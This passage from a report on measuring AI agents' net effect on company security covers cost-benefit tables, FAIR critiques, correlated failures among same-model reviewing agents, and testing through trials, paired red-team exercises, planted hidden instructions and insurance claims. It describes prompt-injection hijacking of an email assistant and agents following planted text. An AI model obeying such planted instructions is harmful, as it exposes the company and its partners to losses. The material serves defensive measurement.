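| B's added chance of a breach | 0.02 to 3 points | −$52,000 to +$97,000 |
| Chance of a breach without agents | 1% to 9% | +$6,000 to −$124,000 |
| Cost of a breach | $1 million to $14 million | −$7,000 to −$124,000 |
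| Share of breaches A prevents | 0% to 40% | +$2,000 to −$70,000 |
| C's added chance of a breach | 0.02 to 1 point | −$47,000 to +$2,000 |
| Share of breaches C prevents | 0% to 20% | −$28,000 to −$58,000 |
| A's added chance of a breach | 0.01 to 0.5 points | −$48,000 to −$23,000 |
| Chance of an accident with C | 0.1% to 10% | −$45,000 to −$25,000 |

Most of these ranges are guesses too. The 3 points for B come from the earlier high case for an assistant that can draft messages but not send them outside the organization. The $14 million is the average loss in Cyentia Institute's data, where the median is $603,000.

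The estimate assumes the same cost for breaches that agents prevent and breaches they cause, so changing that cost changes the size of the result but not whether it is a gain or a loss. A company that only wants to know whether its agents help can therefore spend less effort estimating the cost and more estimating the probabilities. This no longer holds if the costs differ. The benefit would disappear if each breach caused by an agent cost about $16 million and other breaches cost $5 million each.

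The amount of risk B can add before the agents make the company less secure overall depends on the controls on C. The limit is 1.06 points with those controls and 0.3 points without them. B's uncontrolled exposure of 1 point is just inside the higher limit, but that margin is unreliable because the earlier estimates for an email assistant ranged from 0.1% to 26%. Both limits also assume that employees would have no assistant without B. If they would instead have connected private assistants that added 1 point, replacing those with a controlled B would lower the risk by 0.8 points.

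Several inputs can be wrong at once. The next table varies the two that say most about the agents themselves, again with the other controls in place:

| Share of breaches A prevents | B adds 0.2 points | B adds 1 point | B adds 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$16,000 | +$24,000 | +$124,000 |
| 25% | −$43,000 | −$3,000 | +$97,000 |
| 40% | −$70,000 | −$30,000 | +$70,000 |

The agents help in five of the nine cells. But if all nine were equally likely, the agents would increase net losses by $17,000 on average, because the bad results are larger than the good ones. A company that plans around the most likely case could miss this.

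With more inputs, a computer can do the same job by Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each input from its range, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses this method to combine experts' estimates of how much AI adds to a baseline risk. The output is a range of results with a probability for each, but it is only as reliable as the input ranges.

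### The FAIR method and its critics

Companies that express cyber risk in money often use Factor Analysis of Information Risk, or FAIR. FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss" and breaks it into parts:

- **Threat event frequency** is how often something acts in a way that could cause a loss.
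- **Susceptibility** is the probability that such an event does cause one.
- **Primary loss** is the direct damage, such as downtime and recovery work.
- **Secondary loss** comes from other people's reactions, such as lawsuits, fines and lost customers.

Multiplying threat event frequency by susceptibility gives the frequency of losses. B's 1 point, for example, comes from ten injection campaigns a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a serious loss. FAIR also covers accidents and technological causes, so it can include C's deleted database.

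FAIR ranks an attacker's capability and a control's strength on the same scale, and an attacker who ranks above the control always succeeds. This rule suits agents badly because, with prompt injection, the same attacker can fail fifty times and then succeed with slightly different wording. FAIR allows analysts to skip this comparison and estimate susceptibility directly.

The original model also doesn't describe how controls change the other factors. According to the FAIR Institute's *A FAIR Framework for Effective Cyber Risk Management* (2025), an extension called FAIR-CAM does. The omission matters a lot for agents because, in the example, the assumed effect of the controls determines whether the estimate shows a net gain or a net loss in security.

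Critics often object that the results are guesswork. *Modelling cyber risk*, an article on the news site Risk.net, describes a dispute about this among bank risk managers. FAIR Institute's *Quantitative Risk Analysis* presents a conversation in reply, in which a skeptic admits to choosing risk ratings without asking colleagues for estimates of lost revenue or response costs. This is a fair reply to people who prefer labels like "medium", since those are guesses too, but it doesn't make the dollar figures right, and people may trust them more than labels. Harner, Beck and Fleisher (2020), in *Know your cyber blind spots*, warn that tools based on frequency and severity create "a false sense of security". *Precise cyber modelling ‘a pipe dream’, expert says* quotes Jack Jones, who created FAIR, telling banks to "get over this notion of precision". On that advice, the company in the example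 should report a range that includes zero instead of −$43,000.

Another criticism is that FAIR leaves open how to get the data and check the result. Peters and Eian (2026), in *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events*, tried to replace expert guesses with monitoring data from 110,924 machines at 23 organizations. Their model used one week's data to predict which machines would appear in a security incident the following week. Given one machine that appeared in an incident and one that didn't, the model ranked the first higher about 90% of the time. The method doesn't estimate costs, and an incident in this data may not cause a loss. Still, a company could try the same approach with its agents' logs once it had enough incidents to train a model.

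A deeper objection applies to any formula that multiplies probability by cost. *Towards a Reconceptualisation of Cyber Risk* (2018) quotes the risk analyst Cox, who wrote in 2008 that such numbers leave out the "planning, learning, and adaptive replanning of intelligent attackers". In the example, the controls on B remove 0.8 points of exposure. If attackers turn to other ways in and half of that exposure reappears elsewhere, the net effect shrinks from −$43,000 to −$23,000. If all of it reappears, the net effect is −$3,000. An estimate should therefore allow for some exposure reappearing elsewhere, especially for a company that attackers have deliberately targeted.

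Comparing companies wouldn't avoid these problems. Woods and Böhme show in *SoK* that simple statistics can link higher security spending to more compromises. But once studies account for each organization's threat and exposure, better security helps explain lower rates of compromise.

### Agents that fail together

The estimate adds up the agents' exposures as if they failed independently, but if several agents run on the same model, one flaw can affect them all. Suppose a company has ten agents, each with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $5 million loss. The expected loss is $50,000 a year whether they fail independently or together. But the company will almost never lose more than $5 million in a year if they fail independently, while it has a 0.1% chance of losing $50 million if they always fail together.

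Shared failures also weaken agents that check one another. Say that a reviewing agent misses 10% of dangerous actions. Two independent reviewers would both miss only 1%. If their errors are correlated, the share that both miss is:

both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the miss rate and ρ is the correlation between errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between agents on the same model that answered forecasting questions. Ten such agents were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters, and together they did no better than one agent. With that correlation, two reviewers would both miss about 7% of dangerous actions.

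Choosing models from different developers may help less than buyers expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

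The forecasting figures probably overstate the problem. A surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, so even people working separately would have correlated errors. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues more generally that a claim of excessive agreement depends on what the researcher would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions the test includes. None of these tests involved security work. But in the browser tests described earlier, attackers also beat all six other models on about 90% of the tasks where they beat Claude Sonnet 5.

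Products with different names may depend on the same underlying model. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out that buying from several vendors doesn't spread the risk in that case. It also notes that when products share a model, one correction by the provider can help every user. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, list other events that would affect all of a model's users at once, such as a security flaw in the provider's servers or a regulator taking the model off the market. They include a second provider among the possible remedies, as long as the spare capacity is real.

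For agent A, the backup could be the old queue and enough analysts to work through it. With that backup, a two-week outage would reduce the company's expected yearly benefit from A by only about $1,900, as long as attackers didn't time their attacks for the outage. If nobody could take over the triage, the loss would be larger, because the company would be worse protected than before it had A.

### Losses that fall on customers and partners

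The net effect as estimated so far includes only the company's own losses. FAIR's secondary loss covers the company's losses when customers or partners sue or leave, but not the harm they bear themselves. After the Drift theft, for example, hundreds of Drift's customers may have had to investigate and replace credentials, mostly at their own expense.

These losses can be very large. In Verizon's claims data, flaws or malware in widely used software caused only 2% of claims, but the top 2.5% of those claims exceeded $100 million. Some had reached the policy limit, so the victims' real losses were higher. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021) examined the 50 largest incidents that affected several organizations. Insiders or third parties caused or contributed to 34 of them, and those 34 accounted for 99% of the recorded losses. The costliest usually spread through trusted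 access or shared data, which an agent that writes to partners also has. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) says the August 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover sent "shock waves" through the British economy.

Suppose a hijacked agent B sends convincing payment requests to the company's partners, who lose $30 million and recover none of it. With controls in place, B's hijacking risk is 0.2 percentage points a year, which adds $60,000 to the partners' expected annual loss. The company is $43,000 a year better off, but the company and its partners together are $17,000 a year worse off. Their combined result is a net loss whenever one hijacking would cost the partners more than $21.5 million.

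The same calculation should include the harm that agents prevent. If ordinary breaches also expose customers' data, customers benefit when agent A stops some of those breaches. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring agents, compares this protection to a fire-resistant roof, which makes the neighbors' houses safer too.

A company can list losses to outsiders in a separate column, so that its managers see both the company's own position and the combined figure. A hospital or public agency has good reason to base its decision on the combined figure. Contracts and liability law determine how much of the outsiders' losses a private company has to pay for, but its partners could reasonably ask to see those losses before they agree to accept messages from an agent.

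### When the worst case should outweigh the average

Two sources disagree about how often a cyber loss threatens a company's survival. In Cyentia Institute's data, the largest 5% of losses exceeded the victim's annual revenue. In Verizon's, the threshold for the largest 2.5% of losses was only 7% of revenue at small companies and no more than 2% at larger ones. Cyentia relies on public records, which are more complete for major losses, so its sample probably contains too many of them. Verizon relies on insurance claims, which leave out uninsured losses and stop at the policy limit, so its sample probably contains too few.

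Insurers already treat risks with the same average differently. As *Underwriting the Agent Economy* explains, they must hold much more capital when losses vary more. A company can make a similar adjustment by giving extra weight to losses that would use up most of its money. One common method values money by its logarithm:

weighted loss = W × ln(W ÷ (W − L))

W is the amount the company could lose before it failed, L is the loss, and ln is the natural logarithm. If W is $50 million, a $5 million loss counts as about $5.3 million, and a $45 million loss counts as $115 million. The weight grows without limit as the loss approaches $50 million.

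Suppose that company could give a coding agent wider access to production. Faster repairs would save $25,000 a year, but the agent would bring a 1 in 3,000 yearly chance of a $45 million loss. That risk costs an average of $15,000 a year, leaving an average gain of $10,000. But the weighted cost is about $38,000, which is more than the savings, so the company should refuse. A company with $5 billion to lose could accept, because its weighted cost would be only slightly more than $15,000.

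The weak point of this estimate is the 1 in 3,000 probability, which nobody can measure. If the true figure were 1 in 10,000, the weighted cost would be about $11,500 and the smaller company should accept. That uncertainty is another reason to start with controls that limit the damage.

Insurance can cover part of a very large loss, but it may not cover one caused by an AI agent. Leung and colleagues compared 26 insurance products and exclusions. Some insurers now cover agents' failures, others exclude losses that involve AI, and many older policies don't address such losses. None of the products publicly offered cover for the combined losses when one model provider's failure affects many insured companies at once.

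## Testing the estimate with trials, exercises and insurance claims

The estimate for the company with three agents depended heavily on two guesses: how many breaches agent A prevents and how much exposure agent B adds. At a 4% yearly chance of a breach, the company would expect only one in 25 years, which is too few to check those guesses. It can instead measure more frequent events, such as test attacks that its team misses.

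### How many organizations a trial would need

Suppose researchers randomly divide organizations into two groups, give agents to one group and count the breaches in both for a year. Each group needs roughly this many organizations:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the yearly chance of a breach without agents and p₂ is the chance with them. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that if agents made no difference, the trial would wrongly report one 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance that the trial detects a real change from p₁ to p₂. For a fall from 5% to 4%:

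n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0384) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 6,700

The trial would therefore need more than 13,000 organizations willing to let a lottery decide whether they use agents. For a fall in the miss rate from 20% to 10%, the same formula gives a much smaller number:

n = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.09) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 200

That is 200 test attacks in each group, which a single company could run within a year. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 20% to 15%, would take about 900 per group.

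These numbers apply only if the attacks are independent. If a company writes ten attacks and makes 20 versions of each, the results within each set of 20 will probably be similar. If the correlation between versions is 0.1, the company would need 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many attacks, or about 570 per group. Writing more distinct attacks is usually a better use of time than making many versions of a few.

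A benefit measured on test attacks may also be smaller in practice. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), a review of 18 studies of security controls, gives the example of requiring a second proof of identity at login. In a Microsoft study, this cut the risk of an account takeover by 99%. But when the insurance broker Marsh compared 11 controls across whole organizations, this one had the weakest link to fewer insurance claims, possibly because organizations don't require it for every account. Testing the estimate therefore requires both tests inside a company and data on real losses.

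Any test of the estimate should measure security gains and new exposure in the same organization. Microsoft's phishing trial measured only the gains, and Gray Swan's competition measured only the exposure. IBM's study has figures on both, but only from organizations that had already been breached. Combining a gain from one company with an exposure from another can be misleading, because the agent that catches the most attacks may also have the widest access.

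### Giving departments agents in random order

A company that plans to give agents to every department can learn from the order in which it does so:

1. Divide the departments into four groups of similar size and draw lots for the order.
2. Choose the main outcome in advance, such as account takeovers per 100 employees, and describe the process that the agents will replace.
3. Give agents to one more group each quarter.
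4. In each quarter, compare the departments that have agents with those still waiting.
5. Count incidents that the agents caused or made possible, along with all the others.

Comparing departments within the same quarter keeps a general rise in attacks from distorting the result. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) reports that incidents at 15 organizations fell by 35% on average after they adopted new controls. But it compared each organization only with its own past. Organizations tend to add controls after an unusually bad year, and incidents would probably have fallen the next year even without them.

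The main weakness of a staggered rollout is that departments share a network. A thief who steals the finance agent's token may use it to attack the sales department, which has no agents yet. The company should therefore count each incident in the department where it began. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) includes this problem, known as contamination, in its checklist for randomized trials. The checklist also includes intention-to-treat analysis, which here means counting a department as having agents from its assigned date, even if its staff barely use them. Otherwise the comparison would favor departments that adopted the agents quickly, which may also be more careful in other ways.

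A triage agent is harder to test this way because one security operations center (SOC) usually serves the whole company, but the SOC can still send the agent alerts from only some departments. A small company may also have too few account takeovers to compare, so it could instead count something more common, such as employees who enter a password on a fake login page.

### Attack exercises with the agents on and off

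In a paired exercise, a red team attacks the company twice under similar conditions, once with the agents running and once with them switched off and their credentials disabled. The attackers get a fixed target, such as a dummy record in the customer database, and a fixed time limit. They may use any route, including stealing an agent's key or planting text for it to read. The company randomly chooses which attack comes first and doesn't tell the defenders when either will start.

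The company should measure whether the attackers reach the target and how long the defenders take to remove them. These results reflect both the help the agents give the defenders and the extra way in they give the attackers. If the attackers succeed less often with the agents on, the agents help overall. The company should also record the route each attack took, because if most of the successful attacks went through one agent, restricting that agent might be enough.

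Pairing can also reduce the number of attacks needed. Suppose the defenders catch 12% of all attacks only when the agents are on, and 2% only when the agents are off. The miss rate again falls from 20% to 10%, but detecting the change takes about 108 attacks, each run twice, for a total of 216 runs instead of 400.

A team will recognize an attack it has seen in an earlier exercise, so the company needs either two equally difficult versions of the attack or two teams. Exercises may also make the defenders better. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) matched companies' self-assessments with insurance claims and found that companies that run breach drills were 13% less likely to have a material event. Better management may explain some of that difference, but if drills do help, teams will do better in later exercises whether or not the agents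 are on.

Full exercises are expensive, too. Even if the agents cut the attackers' success rate from 80% to 40%, it would take about 20 exercises with the agents and 20 without to detect the drop reliably. A company that can afford three of each will find weaknesses to fix, but it won't learn much about the agents' net effect on security.

### Planting attacks and instructions in daily work

Planted tests are cheaper. A company can add eight test attacks a week to its ordinary alerts and reported emails, or 400 in 50 weeks, and randomly assign half of the tests to the agent and half to the process it used before. If staff report 500 emails a week, eight more would hardly change the analysts' workload or make them more vigilant.

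At the same time, the company plants harmless instructions in emails, documents and logs its agents read. For example, a hidden line might tell the email assistant to forward a dummy file to an address the company controls. If the file arrives, the attack worked.

If an agent follows none of n different instructions, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n:

| Different instructions planted, none followed | Highest plausible success rate |
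|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 150 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |

These three rates are the high, middle and low guesses for the chance that a campaign hijacks the invented company's email assistant. The company could therefore narrow that part of its estimate considerably within a year. But the limit applies only to attacks like the planted ones, so some testers should revise their text after each failure, as a determined attacker would.

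The biggest danger in these tests is making them too easy. The *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* from Resilience, a cyber insurer, warns security leaders not to take "false comfort" in falling click rates on phishing tests, because real attackers now use cloned voices and more convincing messages. Testing AI agents with crude planted instructions could be just as misleading.

Planted attacks also deceive staff, so the checklist for randomized trials calls for ethics approval that covers the deception and for a debriefing afterwards. The company needs a private list of every planted item so that it doesn't count its own tests as real incidents or leave an instruction in an old document where an agent could still follow it.

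### Comparing insurance claims

Insurers can study real losses at thousands of companies. At each renewal, an insurer could ask which agents a policyholder runs, how long it has run them, and what they can access. It could then compare the next year's claims with those of similar policyholders without agents. If the insurer counts every claim, including those that agents caused, the comparison reflects both the losses agents prevent and the losses they cause.

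Insurers already use claims to compare other products. *Ranking Email Security Solutions*, Tyra's study for At-Bay, an insurer that also sells security services, compares email filters using claims from 2018 to 2022. Claim rates ranged from 0.097% for Mimecast customers to 0.148% for Barracuda customers, and At-Bay changed its prices to reflect the results. If those rates are the share of policies with a claim, a reliable comparison of the two products would take about 74,000 policies for each. At-Bay had issued about 40,000 in total, so part of the ranking may be due to chance.

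Large differences are easier to detect. In At-Bay's *Performance of email security slips as email-related cyber incidents increase 30%* (2025), businesses that ran their own VPN equipment, which lets staff connect to the company's network from outside, were nearly four times as likely to suffer ransomware as those with a cloud-based VPN or none. Sophos replaced Mimecast as the top-ranked email filter in the same study, so a ranking of agents could also go out of date within a few years.

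Insurers can also read too much into a striking pattern. At-Bay's *2026 InsurSec Report* (2026) found that all the companies that avoided full encryption when the ransomware group Akira attacked them had expert monitoring around the clock. At-Bay sells such monitoring. The finding doesn't show how many companies with monitoring were fully encrypted anyway. If ten escaped and 40 didn't, only one in five monitored companies would have escaped. A study of agents should therefore start with all the companies that have them, not just those that came through an attack well.

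Even a big insurer might struggle to detect a modest effect of agents on claims. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) reports a claim rate of 1.54% at Coalition, an insurer with more than 100,000 policyholders. To detect a one-fifth fall in that rate, Coalition would need about 22,600 policyholders with agents and the same number without. If only 5,000 had agents, it could not reliably detect a fall smaller than about 30%.

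### How self-selection misleads

Companies with an email filter had more claims than those without one, but Tyra didn't publish the comparison. He considered it "both invalid and misleading" because larger companies are more likely to buy a filter and to have a claim. In At-Bay's 2025 data, companies with revenue above $100 million filed claims nearly seven times as often as those below $25 million.

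The same thing could easily happen with agents. In this invented example, agents cut claims by one-fifth at both small and large companies:

| | Small companies | Large companies | All companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without agents | 90 claims from 9,000 (1%) | 60 from 1,000 (6%) | 150 from 10,000 (1.5%) |
| With agents | 32 claims from 4,000 (0.8%) | 288 from 6,000 (4.8%) | 320 from 10,000 (3.2%) |

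Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that agents double the number of claims.

Companies may also invest in security because they have had an incident, or notice more incidents once they have staff to look for them. Either could explain why *Digital Adoption and Cyber Security* (2025) found that Canadian firms with one or two security employees were somewhat more likely to report an incident than firms with none, although the difference could also be chance.

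Self-selection can also make a product look better than it is, as in IBM's data. The review of security controls cites a study of ransomware victims in which 69% of those with the stronger logins paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without. A login check doesn't help a company restore its files, so the difference is more likely due to better backups at the companies with stronger logins.

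Insurers can reduce these errors in several ways:

- **Compare similar companies.** They should match policyholders on size, industry, earlier claims and other security products.
- **Use each company's own history.** If claims at companies that adopted agents fell by 10% while claims at similar companies rose by 10%, the second group shows what would probably have happened without agents.
- **Check a loss that agents can't affect.** About 17% of Resilience's claims in the first half of 2026 were over wrongful data collection, such as tracking software on websites. If companies with security agents also have far fewer of these claims, they are probably more careful in general.
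- **Make the offer at random.** An insurer could offer a free agent to half of its policyholders, chosen by lot, and compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't.

Offering the agent to randomly chosen policyholders is the most convincing method, but it needs many more policyholders because some will decline. If half accept and the agent cuts their claims by one-fifth, claims across everyone offered the agent fall by only one-tenth. At Coalition's claim rate, each group would need about 95,000 policyholders. Several insurers would have to pool their data, or count something more common than claims.

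Insurers need to know more than whether a company has agents, whichever method they use. The review of controls found that how an organization runs a control matters more than whether it has one.

### What insurers know about agents so far

In the first half of 2026, the insurer Resilience had no losses from prompt injection, attacks on models or misuse of agents. Its customers are mostly mid-size and large companies, so this is some of the best evidence that such losses have been uncommon. The strength of that evidence depends on how many customers ran agents. If 200 did, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no losses in six months at a true rate of 3% a year, which is above the roughly 1.7% at which the invented company's agents stop helping. The period also ended before AI-assisted attacks rose in the fall, and insurers may record agent losses under older categories, as breach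 investigators do.

Security agents might help most by catching attempts to deceive people, such as phishing and fake payment requests, which caused 85.3% of Resilience's losses. An agent that caught even a small share of these attempts would prevent more losses than the portfolio has so far lost to agents, but the data don't show that agents do catch them.

Public records are even less useful for setting prices. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, describes a September study by the research organization RAND. It found that 84% of 713 public generative AI incidents involved misinformation or deepfakes, and that 60% of 249 lawsuits were about how developers trained their models or used others' intellectual property. Sellers (2026) points out in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that companies that merely use AI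 barely appear in the data.

Insurers are changing their policies. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury caused by generative AI. RAND has no figures on how many have done so. Berkley filed a much broader exclusion that covers any use of AI. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their cyber policies. It is unclear whether an agent that acts on its own counts as an attacker under the usual definitions.

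An insurer can exclude a risk it doesn't want to cover without having measured it. Low premiums don't prove that agents are safe either. According to S&P Global, cyber premiums fell steeply in early 2026, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes the risk from agents as "largely unpriced" in existing policies. A company could ask its insurer for quotes with and without its agents. If the quotes are identical, the insurer may not have considered the agents.

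### What to record, and when to change course

A company should start recording these figures before its first agent goes live, because it can't reconstruct the baseline later:

- the number of agents, the tasks they complete, and the share of work for which the required controls are on
- the share of test attacks missed, with and without agents
- the time from the first sign of an attack until someone stops it
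- the number of planted instructions that agents follow, out of the total
- the cost of every harmful event, whether or not an agent was involved
- the largest loss that each agent's access could cause

It should also decide in advance which results will change what an agent may do:

| Decision | Results that justify it |
|---|---|
| Expand: allow one more kind of action | The agents still reduce expected losses on pessimistic figures, and the company could survive the worst loss from the new access |
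| Restrict: remove access or add approval | An agent follows a planted instruction that could have caused a serious loss, uses access its task didn't need, or often runs with its controls off |
| Withdraw | A security agent shows no gain after the planned number of tests, a business agent adds more expected loss than its work is worth, or the company can't survive the worst loss and can't narrow the access |

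Suppose the invented company faces ten intrusions a year, each of which would cost $100,000 if the team missed it. The old process missed 40 of 200 test attacks, and the security agent missed 20. The agent's miss rate is ten percentage points lower, with a 95% confidence interval of three to 17 points. If the true improvement is three points, the agent saves $30,000 a year.

The email assistant followed none of 150 planted instructions, but a campaign's chance of hijacking it could still be as high as 2%. A 2% chance would add about $30,000 a year in expected losses and cancel the saving, using the earlier guesses of ten campaigns a year, a 5% chance that a hijacking leads to a serious loss, and a cost of $3 million per loss. The company should keep both agents as they are and continue testing. If the assistant resisted 300 different instructions, the same guesses would put its added loss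 at no more than about $15,000 a year, and the agents would reduce losses overall even on pessimistic figures.

The company should decide in advance when it will consider expanding an agent's access. If it checks the results every week and expands access at the first good one, it will eventually do so because of a lucky result. It should also repeat the tests whenever the vendor changes the model. It shouldn't wait for a review date to restrict access, because removing access for a few weeks usually does far less harm than a second serious incident.
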